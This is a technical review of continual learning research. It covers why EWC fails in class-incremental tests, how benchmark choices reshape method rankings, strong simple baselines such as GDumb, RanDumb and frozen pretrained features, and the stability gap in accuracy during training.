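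*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more mechanical explanation. It splits the gradient on a new image into a part that helps the network learn the new task and a part that suppresses the old classes. The suppressing part differs from image to image, but the penalty's gradient depends only on the current weights, so it is the same for every image. At best, then, the penalty offsets the average suppression. More accurate estimates F_i of the curvature of the old task's loss therefore won't fix EWC in this condition. The paper's own method applies the protective signal to the network's activity before the weight update forms, and the paper reports that this beats weight-penalty methods on standard benchmarks without replay.

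Methods can get around the problem without replay, although van de Ven and Tolias concluded in 2019 that replay seemed necessary. The 2022 comparison included a classifier that learns a separate generative model of each class and picks whichever model fits a test image best, so it compares classes at test time. It scored 93.8% on Split MNIST and 46.8% on Split CIFAR-100, where joint training reached 49.8%. Among more common methods, those that store examples still typically do better in class-incremental learning than those that don't, according to *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026).

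### Five requirements for a fair test

Before the 2019 comparison, Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, had argued that the standard experiments made regularisation methods look better than they were. They proposed five requirements and asked that a paper either meet each one or openly say that it doesn't:

1. Data from later tasks should resemble earlier data closely enough that the network sometimes confidently mistakes new for old.
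2. All tasks should share one output head.
3. The network should not receive task labels at test time.
4. The network should not be free to retrain on old tasks.
5. There should be more than two tasks.

The running example is a Mars rover that meets new kinds of terrain. It uses the same outputs to drive its motors everywhere, and it can't practise on rock again without driving back to it. Permuted MNIST would be like randomly rewiring all the rover's sensors whenever the terrain changed.

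The first requirement is that new tasks resemble old ones, because new situations in the world usually look confusingly like old ones. A freshly shuffled digit looks unlike anything the network has seen. Farquhar and Gal measured the difference early in training on a second task, using the entropy of the network's predictions, which is close to zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on one class. The average entropy was 0.003 when the first task was the digits 0 to 4 and the second was 5 to 9, and 0.453 when the second task was a shuffled copy of MNIST.

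The gradient on the score for class k is p_k − y_k, so when the network is nearly certain that a new 7 is an old 1, the gradient on the score for 1 is close to its maximum. Across 100 runs, Farquhar and Gal found that in the first batches of the new task, gradients in the last layer were much larger on split digits than on shuffled ones. The penalty doesn't depend on the data, so the new task's gradients overwhelm it early on with split digits, while with shuffled digits it has a real influence throughout training.

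They then tested this explanation by multiplying the penalty by 10, 100 and 1,000 on Split MNIST, but none of these increases helped significantly. They concluded that the penalty was probably pulling in the wrong direction as well as too weakly, which fits de Haan and colleagues' later argument. A second reason not to rely too heavily on the unfamiliar look of shuffled images is that EWC scored 25% on Permuted MNIST in the class-incremental condition, where the images were just as unfamiliar. Shuffling seems to protect EWC only when the tasks also share their ten labels.

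Separate heads help regularisation methods more directly. After four tasks, a network with a shared head may classify a 1 as a 7, a digit it was trained on more recently. Separate heads rule that answer out. Farquhar and Gal found that networks trained with regularisation methods could mostly still distinguish the classes within an old task if given the task's identity. They add that with this information, one could usually train a separate classifier for each task. In the 2022 comparison, small separate networks scored 99.6% on Split MNIST, slightly above both EWC and replay of stored images.

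### The Split MNIST experiment

Farquhar and Gal compared EWC with variational continual learning (VCL), a method that keeps a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. For each new task, VCL uses the distribution from the previous task as its starting assumption, so it penalizes changes more for weights that earlier data determined more precisely. They also tested a version of VCL that stores 40 images per task, and a form of generated replay that trains an image generator for each class.

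With a separate head for each pair, every method succeeded. With one shared head, VCL and EWC forgot every pair but the latest, while generated replay reached 96% accuracy. VCL with stored images scored between plain VCL and generated replay, and its advantage over plain VCL seemed to come entirely from the stored images. On Permuted MNIST, however, plain VCL had done well, and training on stored images without VCL's penalty had done badly, so which part of the method matters depends on the benchmark.

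Another version of the experiment kept the training from the shared-head experiment and changed only the test, hiding all outputs except the two for the correct pair. All the methods succeeded again. The difference between complete success and complete failure therefore came from which outputs the networks could choose from during the test.

Farquhar and Gal acknowledged that they did not tune their settings carefully. But van de Ven and Tolias later searched widely for the best penalty strength and still got 20% accuracy from EWC in the class-incremental condition, so poor tuning doesn't explain the failure.

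Harder images or better metrics would not have exposed the problem. Replacing the digits with Fashion MNIST, small pictures of clothing, lowered accuracy, but the methods still differed greatly with a shared head and little with separate heads. Farquhar and Gal mention the work on backward transfer and similar metrics, but argue that even a well-chosen metric is unhelpful when the experiment doesn't match what continual learning is for. For EWC with separate heads, each entry R(i,j) in the accuracy matrix would be close to 0.99, so backward transfer and forgetting would both be near zero. Both calculations would be correct, but if the test only offers a choice between 0 and 1, the matrix can't show that the network would have called the 1 a 7 if 7 had been an option.

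Their fourth and fifth requirements mattered less in this experiment, or mattered in a different way. When they cycled through the five tasks five times, the regularisation methods still did badly, so retraining didn't hide the failure. Stopping after two tasks would have hidden a difference between generated replay and VCL with stored images.

### How much of the network trains

Two papers that use the same test condition may still let different parts of the network learn. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) varied this in *Same Methods, Different Rankings* while keeping the network, task orders and other settings fixed. They used ResNet-18, an image network with eight blocks of layers, and trained either all eight blocks or only the last one, two, three or six. They tested a variant of EWC, synaptic intelligence, LwF, GEM and DER, which they class as a growing architecture, on CIFAR-100,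 MNIST and three datasets in MNIST's format. They ran each combination with 11 task orders, and all the experiments were task-incremental.

The study compared rankings using Kendall's τ. Five methods make ten pairs, and τ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by ten. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The average τ between rankings at different training depths ranged from 0.49 on Fashion MNIST to 0.79 on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Ignoring ties, about one pair in ten switched order at 0.79, and two or three did at 0.49. The rankings from the shallowest and deepest training disagreed most.

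Some of these reversals are clearly real. On CIFAR-100, synaptic intelligence averaged 57% and GEM 52% when only the last block was trained. When the whole network was trained, GEM reached 71% and synaptic intelligence 63%. The standard deviation across task orders was two points or less in each case. LwF and DER stayed at the top at every depth.

The low τ on Fashion MNIST is harder to interpret. With the whole network training, the three weakest methods scored 87%, 85% and 82%, with standard deviations of four to six points, so their order can change by chance. Iordache and colleagues also acknowledge that they kept each method's settings fixed across depths, so some methods may have dropped in the ranking because their penalties no longer suited how much of the network was training. Their network started from random weights, so the frozen blocks computed random features, whereas engineers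 who freeze early layers usually start from a network that has already learned useful ones. In that case, the ranking might depend less on depth, or depend on it in a different way.

Changing the dataset shifted some methods' rankings more than changing the training depth did. When the whole network was trained, LwF tied for first on CIFAR-100 but came last on Fashion MNIST.

### Where the boundaries fall, and in what order

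A continuous stream of data, unlike Split MNIST, has no obvious places to divide it into tasks. Korte and colleagues studied this with a small artificial problem. One network, the teacher, maps ten input numbers to two outputs, and its weights drift slowly along a smooth path. A second network, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs at successive points on the path, with no protection against forgetting. They divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks and kept the total at 10,000 training examples, so the student saw 2,000, 1,000 or 200 per task.

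When the path was divided more finely, the student did worse on the parts that differed most from the end of the path and better on the parts that resembled it, even when it had seen them much earlier. Reversing the order of 50 tasks reversed the pattern of retention, and shuffling them removed any relation between a task's position on the path and how well the student retained it.

The finer division also changed the training data, because each task took its examples from a single point on the path. A student with 5 tasks trained on examples from 5 versions of the teacher, and one with 50 tasks on examples from 50. The experiment did not compare continual learning methods, so it shows that the division changes measured forgetting, but not that it changes how methods rank.

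Korte and colleagues' analysis suggests how moving task boundaries could change a benchmark's ranking of methods. If a method acts when a task ends, as EWC does and replay may, moving a boundary changes what the network learns, which may help one method and hurt another. Plain training doesn't use task boundaries, so moving them over the same data leaves the final network unchanged. It still changes the scores for forgetting and backward transfer, because they compare accuracies at the boundaries.

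Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, tested this on real data. They took 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider and trained a network to forecast one property of the traffic, the average duration, ten minutes ahead. The stream, the model and the training budget stayed the same, and they cut the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days. All three lengths leave a remainder of two days after whole weeks, which keeps the days of the week aligned in the same way. The average forecasting errors, multiplied by 1,000, were as follows (lower is better):

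| Method | 9-day tasks | 30-day tasks | 44-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 |
| LwF | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 |

EWC ranks last of the four methods with 9-day tasks and first with 44-day tasks. Finetuning forgets almost nothing with the two shorter task lengths (0.08 and 0.11, in the same units) but much more with the longest (5.71). A researcher who had chosen 30-day tasks would conclude that this stream hardly needs a continual learning method.

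The errors are not quite comparable between columns, because Filat and colleagues rescaled the target within each task by its largest training value, which depends on where the task begins and ends. The order of the methods within a column doesn't have this problem, but some gaps are very small, such as 12.57 against 12.58, and the table gives one figure per combination, without the spread between repeated runs. The change in EWC's rank between 9 and 44 days is suggestive, and the large change in measured forgetting is better established than any particular ranking.

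Random variation in training can reverse a ranking of methods in a way that looks like strong evidence for an effect of task order. In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast the movement of road users on four road layouts. They tested four algorithms on all 24 possible orders of the layouts, with three runs of each combination, for 288 runs in all. For two orders that differed only in their last two tasks, the rankings of the four algorithms by error on the task just learned were exactly opposite. Li and colleagues traced the reversal to random variation in training on the first task, which both orders shared.

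Task order did strongly affect the scores themselves, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation in backward transfer and in the error on newly learned tasks. Nearly all of this effect came from which task was first, because the smallest of the four tasks had too little data for a network to learn it from scratch. In most orders, though, the leading algorithm's margin on these two measures was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On final error, the leader was clearly ahead in 16 or 17 of the 24 orders.

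Other work gives mixed evidence on how much task order matters. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) reports that final performance varied by 2% to 22% across orders, depending on the method and application area. *MedCL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical language tasks, compares methods over eight random orders and tests the differences order by order. Two methods reliably beat replay, but a simple penalty on weight changes did not. A ranking can therefore hold across task orders, and researchers can check whether it does with some extra runs.

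### What a comparison on one benchmark establishes

Artificial benchmarks are still useful, and much of the evidence against trusting a single ranking comes from them. Van de Ven and Tolias could isolate the effect of the test condition because Split MNIST let them change the question put to the model while keeping the same images. Farquhar and Gal could keep training the same and hide some of the outputs. Real data streams rarely allow this control, because their content, order and rate of change all vary together. Korte and colleagues criticise the artificial benchmarks but value them for this control.

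They also say that a comparison on a fixed benchmark reveals differences in how methods behave, but that its findings are "local to that benchmark". If EWC beats generated replay by two points on ten permuted tasks when the network knows the pixel ordering, the comparison shows this only for that sequence, network and settings. To predict the result on another problem, a researcher would need to know how the two problems differ in task similarity, boundary placement, the information available to the learner, and much else that papers often leave out.

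Some findings generalize better than others. EWC's failure in the class-incremental condition has appeared on Split MNIST, Permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, with and without careful tuning, and there is an argument for why it should happen. A lead of a point or two on Split CIFAR-100, measured with one task order and one choice of trainable layers, lacks both that replication and a supporting argument.

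## Can a method score well without learning continually?

Even a stable ranking doesn't show how the top methods got their scores. Researchers usually interpret a high score on Split CIFAR-100 as a sign that a network kept its old knowledge while learning new classes. They can test this interpretation by running a method that doesn't do this, such as one that trains no network until the test begins, or one that never changes its features. Several such methods have matched or beaten those designed for continual learning.

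### Ordinary training with a different optimiser

In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, Hsu and colleagues compared the specialised methods with three simple baselines. Finetuning usually means training with Adam, a popular optimiser. One baseline replaces Adam with Adagrad, which divides each weight's step by the accumulated size of that weight's past gradients g_i:

θ_i ← θ_i − η g_i / √(Σ g_i²)

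A weight that mattered a lot in earlier tasks has a large sum of squared gradients, so Adagrad updates it slowly in later ones. Adagrad may therefore protect such weights somewhat as EWC does, without needing a penalty or a signal that a task has ended. This works only if the optimiser keeps its running sums from one task to the next, as it did in these experiments.

The L2 baseline is EWC with the same importance F_i for every weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found that such a penalty made a network too rigid, but they tried it only on a short sequence of permuted tasks. Hsu's group searched for the best penalty strength in each condition. Their third baseline, naive rehearsal, stores randomly chosen old images and fills half of each training batch with them. Average accuracies on Split MNIST over ten runs, in percent, were:

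| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning with Adam | 93.5 | 55.2 | 19.7 |
| Finetuning with Adagrad | 98.1 | 58.1 | 19.8 |
| L2 | 98.2 | 66.0 | 22.5 |
| EWC | 97.7 | 58.9 | 19.8 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 98.6 | 64.8 | 19.7 |
| Naive rehearsal | 99.4 | 95.2 | 90.8 |
| GEM | 98.4 | 96.2 | 92.2 |

The optimiser matters even more on Permuted MNIST. When the network wasn't told the pixel ordering and didn't have to identify it, finetuning scored 74.1% with Adam and 92.0% with Adagrad. EWC, which ran on top of Adam, scored 91.0%. Compared only with Adam finetuning, EWC shows a gain of about 17 points, but switching finetuning from Adam to Adagrad gives a slightly larger gain.

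The specialised methods did win some comparisons. Synaptic intelligence beat Adagrad by two points on that test, and by 58.5% to 29.1% when the network also had to identify the ordering. Hsu and colleagues also built a sequence of 78 two-class tasks from five datasets. With the best penalty strength, synaptic intelligence and a less resource-intensive variant of EWC finished three to six points above Adagrad. With the worst strength they tried, both fell well below Adagrad, and in a convolutional network they fell below plain Adam. The advantage of these methods therefore depends on tuning the penalty strength, which may be impossible for a deployed system that sees its tasks only once.

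The rehearsal result is the more damaging one for regularisation methods, because the memory was equal. Synaptic intelligence and the EWC variant each keep two extra numbers for every weight, about 1.14 million in all for this network. The same space holds about 1,100 digit images. Storing each pixel in 8 bits instead of 32 made room for 4,400 images and raised class-incremental accuracy to 95.6%. (Digits are very small images, so the same exchange would buy far fewer colour photographs.)

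### Training from scratch at test time

Rehearsal still trains one network through the whole sequence. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020), in *GDumb*, removed that part too. Their method, whose name stands for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", has room for k images and handles each new one as follows:

1. If the image's class is new, or has fewer than its equal share of the k places, store the image. Otherwise discard it.
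2. If the memory is already full, first delete a random image from the largest class.
3. When someone asks for predictions, train a new network from scratch on the stored images alone.

With room for 500 images and ten digits to cover, GDumb keeps about 50 images of each digit. It cannot forget in the usual sense, because no weights carry over from one task to the next, but it also learns nothing from the images it throws away.

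GDumb did well all the same. On Split MNIST with 500 stored images it scored 91.9%, compared with 86.3% for GEM and 87.6% for ER-MIR, a replay method that picks the stored images on which the next update would do most harm. The lead on Split CIFAR-10 grew with the size of the memory:

| Images stored | GDumb | ER-MIR | Plain replay | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 35.0 | 29.8 | 27.5 | 16.8 |
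| 500 | 45.8 | 40.0 | 33.1 | 17.1 |
| 1,000 | 61.3 | 47.6 | 41.3 | 17.5 |

GDumb learned from at most 1,000 of the 50,000 training images that the competing methods saw. The comparison is not quite even, because the test allows only one pass over new images but unlimited reuse of stored ones. GDumb trains on its memory many times with heavy augmentation, so some of its lead must come from training longer. Still, the competing methods learned less from the whole stream than an ordinary network learned from the images those methods had stored.

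GDumb scores below competing methods when they can train longer on each task and the memory is small relative to the number of classes. On CIFAR-100 split into twenty tasks, with 2,000 stored images and repeated passes over the data, GDumb reached 24.1% and iCaRL reached 42.9%. Since GDumb's score reflects only what can be learned from the stored images, the extra 19 points must come from what iCaRL's network retained from images no longer in memory. GDumb also scored eight points below a simple replay method on CIFAR-100 when the network was given each image's task and the memory held 1,105 images. GDumb is a more informative baseline for replay methods than finetuning.

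### Fixed random features

GDumb depends on stored images, so a benchmark that forbids storing them excludes it. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced RanDumb, which complies with that rule because it stores no images. RanDumb also trains no network.

RanDumb flattens an image into a list of pixel values x and computes the cosine and sine of ωᵀx for thousands of random vectors ω, drawn once before any data arrive. The resulting list φ(x) has a useful property. For two images x and y, the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) is approximately exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for different ones. RanDumb then keeps a running mean μ_c of φ(x) for each class and one covariance matrix S, and it assigns a test image to the class with the smallest distance

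(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by S⁻¹ stops directions in which all images vary a lot from dominating the distance. RanDumb computes the means and the covariance from sums over images, so their final values are the same whether the images arrive task by task or shuffled.

The hardest test gave the learner one class at a time and a single pass over the data. Final accuracies, in percent, were:

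| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 10.1 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Replay, 500 stored images | 84.4 | 40.6 | 12.5 |
| PEC, the strongest earlier method | 92.3 | 58.9 | 26.5 |
| RanDumb | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 |
| Joint training, one pass | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 |

Prabhu and colleagues conclude that continual training in this setting produces worse representations than random ones. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because RanDumb differs from most of its rivals in its classifier as well as its features, and a shared output head can fail even when the features beneath it are good. RanDumb's covariance method reached 19.0% on CIFAR-100 using raw pixels instead of random features, well above replay, so the classifier matters a great deal. Separating the effects of the features and the classifier would take a linear probe, which is a new classifier trained on the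 rivals' frozen features.

Joint training in a single pass reached only 33% on CIFAR-100, so no method has much room to score well in that setting. Prabhu and colleagues restrict their conclusion to single-pass learning with little storage. Given 1,000 stored images, GDumb beat RanDumb on CIFAR-10 by 61.2% to 55.6%.

### Features from a pretrained network

Random features are poor, and few engineers would start from them today when they can download a network already trained on a million or more images. In *Continually Learning Representations at Scale*, Galashov, Mitrovic and colleagues (2023) tested such networks on the standard benchmarks. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, froze every layer but the last, and trained a separate output head for each task. They point out that this isn't a continual learning problem, because the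 heads are independent and nothing else changes.

Results on Split CIFAR-100 in the task-incremental condition, in percent, all with the same pretrained network (ReLICv2) where there was one, were:

| | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier published result | 63.3 | 73.7 |
| Joint training without pretraining | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| Frozen features | 79.5 | 86.2 |
| Ordinary finetuning of the whole network | 75.6 | 78.0 |
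| Best variant of finetuning | 83.3 | 87.0 |

Frozen pretrained features beat every method that started from scratch, including joint training. Tuning the whole network improved on them only with adjustments, and only by 3.8 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. The best ten-task result came from updating the pretrained layers at a tenth of the head's learning rate, and the best twenty-task result came from adding the network's original self-supervised training objective. Without those adjustments, finetuning learned each of the twenty tasks better (92.2% just after training) but then lost 15 points to forgetting.

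Split ImageNet is a more extreme case because a network pretrained with ImageNet's labels has already learned the benchmark's classes. Such a network, kept frozen, scored 85.8%, compared with 66.1% for the best earlier method. According to *Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* (2025), researchers commonly train incremental learners from scratch because ImageNet's classes may overlap with the supposedly new ones.

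Even with a frozen network, the shared head still forgot in the class-incremental condition, and the ReLICv2 features reached only 46.9% on ten tasks. Replaying a few old examples to the head raised that to 69.6%, just above the best earlier result of 66.7%. Galashov and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can't show whether a method learns representations continually, since a method that never updates its representation does about as well.

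### Frozen features against continued training in 2026

RanPAC (2023) adapts a pretrained network to the first task, freezes it, and maps its features to much longer vectors through a fixed random layer. It then trains a linear classifier on these vectors by ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights. *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the solution needs only running sums over the data, so updating it task by task gives exactly the same classifier as fitting all the data at once.

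The main alternative keeps the pretrained weights but adds a small trainable correction to them, usually a product of two thin matrices (known as LoRA). Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SplitLoRA*, for example, confine each new correction to directions that the gradients of earlier tasks used least. Saliencro, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BISECT*, compare many of these methods with Fly-CL, which freezes the network throughout and, like RanPAC, fits a ridge classifier to randomly expanded features. All the methods started from the same pretrained vision transformer and learned ten tasks without being told which task a test image came from. Final accuracies, in percent, were:

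| Dataset | Fly-CL (frozen) | BISECT (keeps training) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.2 | 90.6 |
| CUB-200, bird species | 90.6 | 82.1 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fool ImageNet classifiers | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| ImageNet-R, art, cartoons and sketches | 80.9 | 82.2 |
| DomainNet, six visual styles | 83.9 | 85.7 |

The researchers developed BISECT themselves, so they had no motive to favor the frozen method. On CIFAR-100, three years of work on continued training have not produced a lead over the frozen method. Continued training leads on the images that look least like ordinary photographs, by less than two points.

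Longer task sequences hurt some methods that keep training much more than others. With twenty tasks instead of ten, BISECT overtook Fly-CL on ImageNet-A, 56.1% to 54.2%. SD-LoRA, an earlier method that also keeps training, did much worse on the same benchmark. Li and colleagues measured 46.0% for it with twenty tasks and 32.9% with forty, while RanPAC scored 53.5% with forty. Small leads may not be reliable, because SD-LoRA scored 49.1% in the BISECT comparison, three points more than Li and colleagues found on the same twenty-task split with the same kind of network.

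With better pretraining, methods that keep adapting can lose their lead even on unusual images. In *TAP*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) froze CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Their method stores a mean and a covariance for each class and combines them with CLIP's matching of images to class names. It scored 84.2% on CIFAR-100 and 83.1% on ImageNet-R, while the best scores from rivals that kept adapting CLIP were 82.4% and 80.8%. It came first on all nine datasets they tried. Training on ImageNet-R took 161 seconds, compared with 1,728 and 2,410 seconds for two of the adapting methods.

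### When freezing is the right answer

Freezing the network prevents forgetting in its features, takes little compute, and often gives the best accuracy. An engineer who needs to recognise new kinds of bird has little reason to care that a benchmark's designers wanted the features to change. *Episodic looking* (2026) classes a frozen encoder with a small learner on top as a simple form of parameter isolation, an established family of continual learning methods. *LibContinual* (2025) suggests that for many continual learning problems the main difficulty is making good use of the features pretrained models already have.

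On this view, frozen baselines discredit Split CIFAR-100 only as a test of continual representation learning. It can still test how well a classifier learns new classes on top of fixed features. Doing so is a real problem, since Galashov's class-incremental results with and without replay differ by 23 points. *Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?* (2026) explicitly isolates this problem by freezing its protein encoders, so that differences between methods can come only from how they learn new classes.

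This defence holds as long as the pretraining data resemble the data in the stream. *Partition-Invariant Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Closed-Form Aggregation of Sufficient Statistics* (2026) accepts that frozen features are good enough for CIFAR-100 but warns that real data may be very different from anything in the pretraining set. In its own test on shifted data, the shift was mild enough that a frozen network still beat a rival method, 66.0% to 63.0%. Galashov and colleagues found that pretraining hurt when the task was to locate a simple shape within an image. A network trained from scratch did better on that task than networks using either frozen or finetuned pretrained features.

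A pretrained model's coverage also goes out of date. Galashov and colleagues give the example of a language model trained before 2020, which may be unable to write sensibly about COVID. Someone eventually has to update such a model, which again raises the question of how to change a representation without damaging it, now at a much larger scale. They would like researchers to study continual learning during pretraining itself.

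### Do limits on memory or compute repair the benchmarks?

Stricter rules might exclude these baselines. The most common rule limits how many images a method can store, which lowers GDumb's accuracy but not RanDumb's. However, counting images is a poor way to measure memory. RanDumb's best version uses 25,000 features, so its covariance matrix has 625 million entries and takes up about 2.5 gigabytes in single precision, while the entire CIFAR-100 training set takes up about 0.15 gigabytes. A method that stores no images can therefore use many times more memory than one that stores them all. Hsu's group avoided this problem by giving every method the same total memory overhead, though plain rehearsal did very well under that rule.

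Limits on computation can also rely on poor proxies. The "online" rule, meant to reward fast learners, allows only one pass over new data but does not limit the computation in that pass. GEM follows the rule, yet it needed 5,238 seconds of training in one of Prabhu and colleagues' comparisons because it solves an optimisation problem to correct its gradients. EWC took 250 seconds and GDumb 60, on a slower graphics card. However, GDumb's figure covers one training run, and a system that had to answer queries after every task would need a new run each time. A direct limit on total computation would count both GEM's gradient corrections and GDumb's repeated training.

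The RanDumb study ends by recommending benchmarks that limit computation but not memory. Such a limit would penalise retraining from scratch, but not methods that use frozen features. Those methods are among the ones that need the least computation, so the limit would probably widen their lead.

A method has to change its representation only if the data require it. Li and colleagues' results give a rough measure of how much change a dataset requires, because they compare a network tuned on all the tasks jointly with their own method, which adapts the network to the first task and then freezes it. On ImageNet-R split into twenty tasks, the joint network scored 83.7% and theirs 77.1%, so better continual training of the features might gain more than six points. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects, the scores were 67.5% and 66.5%. Galashov and colleagues want benchmarks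 on which a linear classifier over frozen features fails. They prefer this to weakening the pretrained model, because a network pretrained on a small dataset may behave quite differently from a large pretrained model.

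## What does accuracy at the end of a task hide about how forgetting happens?

The accuracy matrix records performance only at the end of each task, so it doesn't show whether a network lost an old task and relearned it between two tests. It also counts only whether each answer was right, so two networks that get the same image wrong are scored the same even if one was much closer to the right answer.

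### The stability gap

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested networks after every training step instead of only at the end of each task, using 1,000 test images per task to limit computation. They trained the networks with replay, using the settings that gave the best final accuracy. When a new task began, accuracy on the old ones dropped sharply and then partly recovered. They named this temporary drop the stability gap. Much of the recovery happens by the end of the task, so the accuracy matrix shows only the loss that remains.

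They proposed measures of the worst moment as well as the last one. Write A_j(n) for accuracy on task j after training step n, and t_j for the step at which training on task j ended. The average minimum accuracy over T tasks is

min-ACC = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j<T} min_{n>t_j} A_j(n)

Worst-case accuracy adds the newest task, so that a network can't score well by refusing to learn:

WC-ACC = (1/T) A_T(t_T) + (1 − 1/T) min-ACC

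Worst-case accuracy can never exceed ordinary average accuracy, because no task's lowest accuracy is above its final one. Another measure, windowed forgetting, is the largest fall in accuracy within any run of w consecutive tests, averaged over tasks. It can be computed without knowing the task boundaries.

On Split MiniImageNet, which divides 100 classes of photographs into twenty tasks, replay finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%, but its average minimum was 0.5%. Less frequent testing misses some of these drops. On Split MNIST, the average minimum was 73% when testing after every step, 77% every ten steps and 91% every hundred. On Split CIFAR-10, testing every hundred steps missed a fall to zero on the fourth task in two of five runs.

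The usual forgetting score can look mild even when accuracy drops sharply during training. In a single pass over Split MNIST, the score was about 5 points, although accuracy had fallen by nearly 40 points within ten steps. This drop also grows faster than ordinary scores suggest as tasks become less alike. When De Lange and colleagues increased the rotation between three rotated-digit tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

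EWC, synaptic intelligence, LwF and GEM also had stability gaps, and the first three had them even on task-incremental Split MNIST, where they normally do well.

The proposed explanation for this temporary forgetting is that the gradient protecting the old tasks is too small when a new task begins. A continual learner's training step combines that gradient with one that lowers the loss on the new task. The network has just finished learning the old tasks, so their loss is near a minimum and their gradient is close to zero. The new task's gradient therefore determines the first steps almost entirely. The protective gradient grows only after the old loss has risen, and then it brings that loss back down. EWC's penalty has no gradient until the weights move, and LwF's also starts at zero because the old and new networks are still identical. On this account, these methods keep old skills partly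 by relearning them.

GEM fits the account less well. Its gap on Split MNIST was larger than replay's, even though it responds to the directions of the gradients and not their size.

The lowest of many noisy accuracy scores tends to fall below the true minimum, although the effect is small with 1,000 test images. On Split MNIST, the minimum was 73.0% with 1,000 images and 72.3% with the full test sets. A low minimum also doesn't prove that a drop was temporary, since an accuracy that declines steadily reaches its minimum at the end, so the accuracy curve is needed as well as the score. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained a network with replay in a single pass over Split CIFAR-100. The average minimum was 10.6% and the final average 20.7%, but the accuracy curves showed no clear gap.

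### Causes and remedies

The gap appears even when replay isn't limited to a small store of old images. Hess and colleagues trained on all the data from every task so far each time a new task began. With several passes over Split CIFAR-100, this joint training had an average minimum accuracy of 22.5% and a final accuracy of 32.2%. This follows from the gradient argument, because a network that has finished learning the old data gets almost no gradient from them, however many examples it sees.

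"Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning" argues that researchers should study the path training takes as well as the loss it minimises. Earlier work had found that a straight line often connects the solution for the old task to the one found by training on both tasks jointly, with low loss on the old task all along it. However, steering training with GEM's gradient projection brought no consistent benefit in the paper's experiments.

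Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found similar evidence in agents that learn by trial and error. The agents had to balance a pole on a cart, and each task mixed their four readings of the cart and pole with a different random matrix, much like Permuted MNIST. Even though the agents could keep training on all earlier tasks, all four algorithms lost much of their performance on an old task after at least one switch. For two of the algorithms, networks on the straight line between the saved solutions performed well throughout, so there was a path that avoided the drop seen in training.

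The optimiser is one reason. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, compared four optimisers under joint training. Average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Optimiser | Split MNIST, final | Split MNIST, minimum | Split CIFAR-10, final | Split CIFAR-10, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 99.0 | 95.9 | 89.5 | 68.7 |
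| Gradient descent with momentum | 99.0 | 72.5 | 89.4 | 52.8 |
| Adam | 99.1 | 71.0 | 90.3 | 63.5 |
| Gain scaling (their method) | 99.0 | 97.6 | 90.6 | 79.5 |

Final accuracy barely distinguishes the four methods, but their minimum accuracy on Split MNIST differs by up to 27 percentage points. Momentum, which Adam also uses, moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, so the network tends to overshoot when the task changes. Gain scaling multiplies the weights by a factor that rises when the network's predictions become uncertain and then decays. The advantage of gain scaling was within the variation between runs on a version of CIFAR-100 whose labels stay the same across tasks.

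The output head is another source of the stability gap. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) trained a network with replay on five CIFAR-100 tasks. They then classified images from the same features using either the trained output head or a nearest-mean classifier, which picks the class whose average representation is closest to the image's. They measured the gap as the largest drop in accuracy on an old task during a new one, divided by the accuracy before the switch. The gap was 54% with the output head and 14% with class averages computed from all the training data. It was 24% when the averages for old classes came only from stored images. Most of the gap therefore came from the head. They tested only once per pass over the data, so they may have missed shorter drops.

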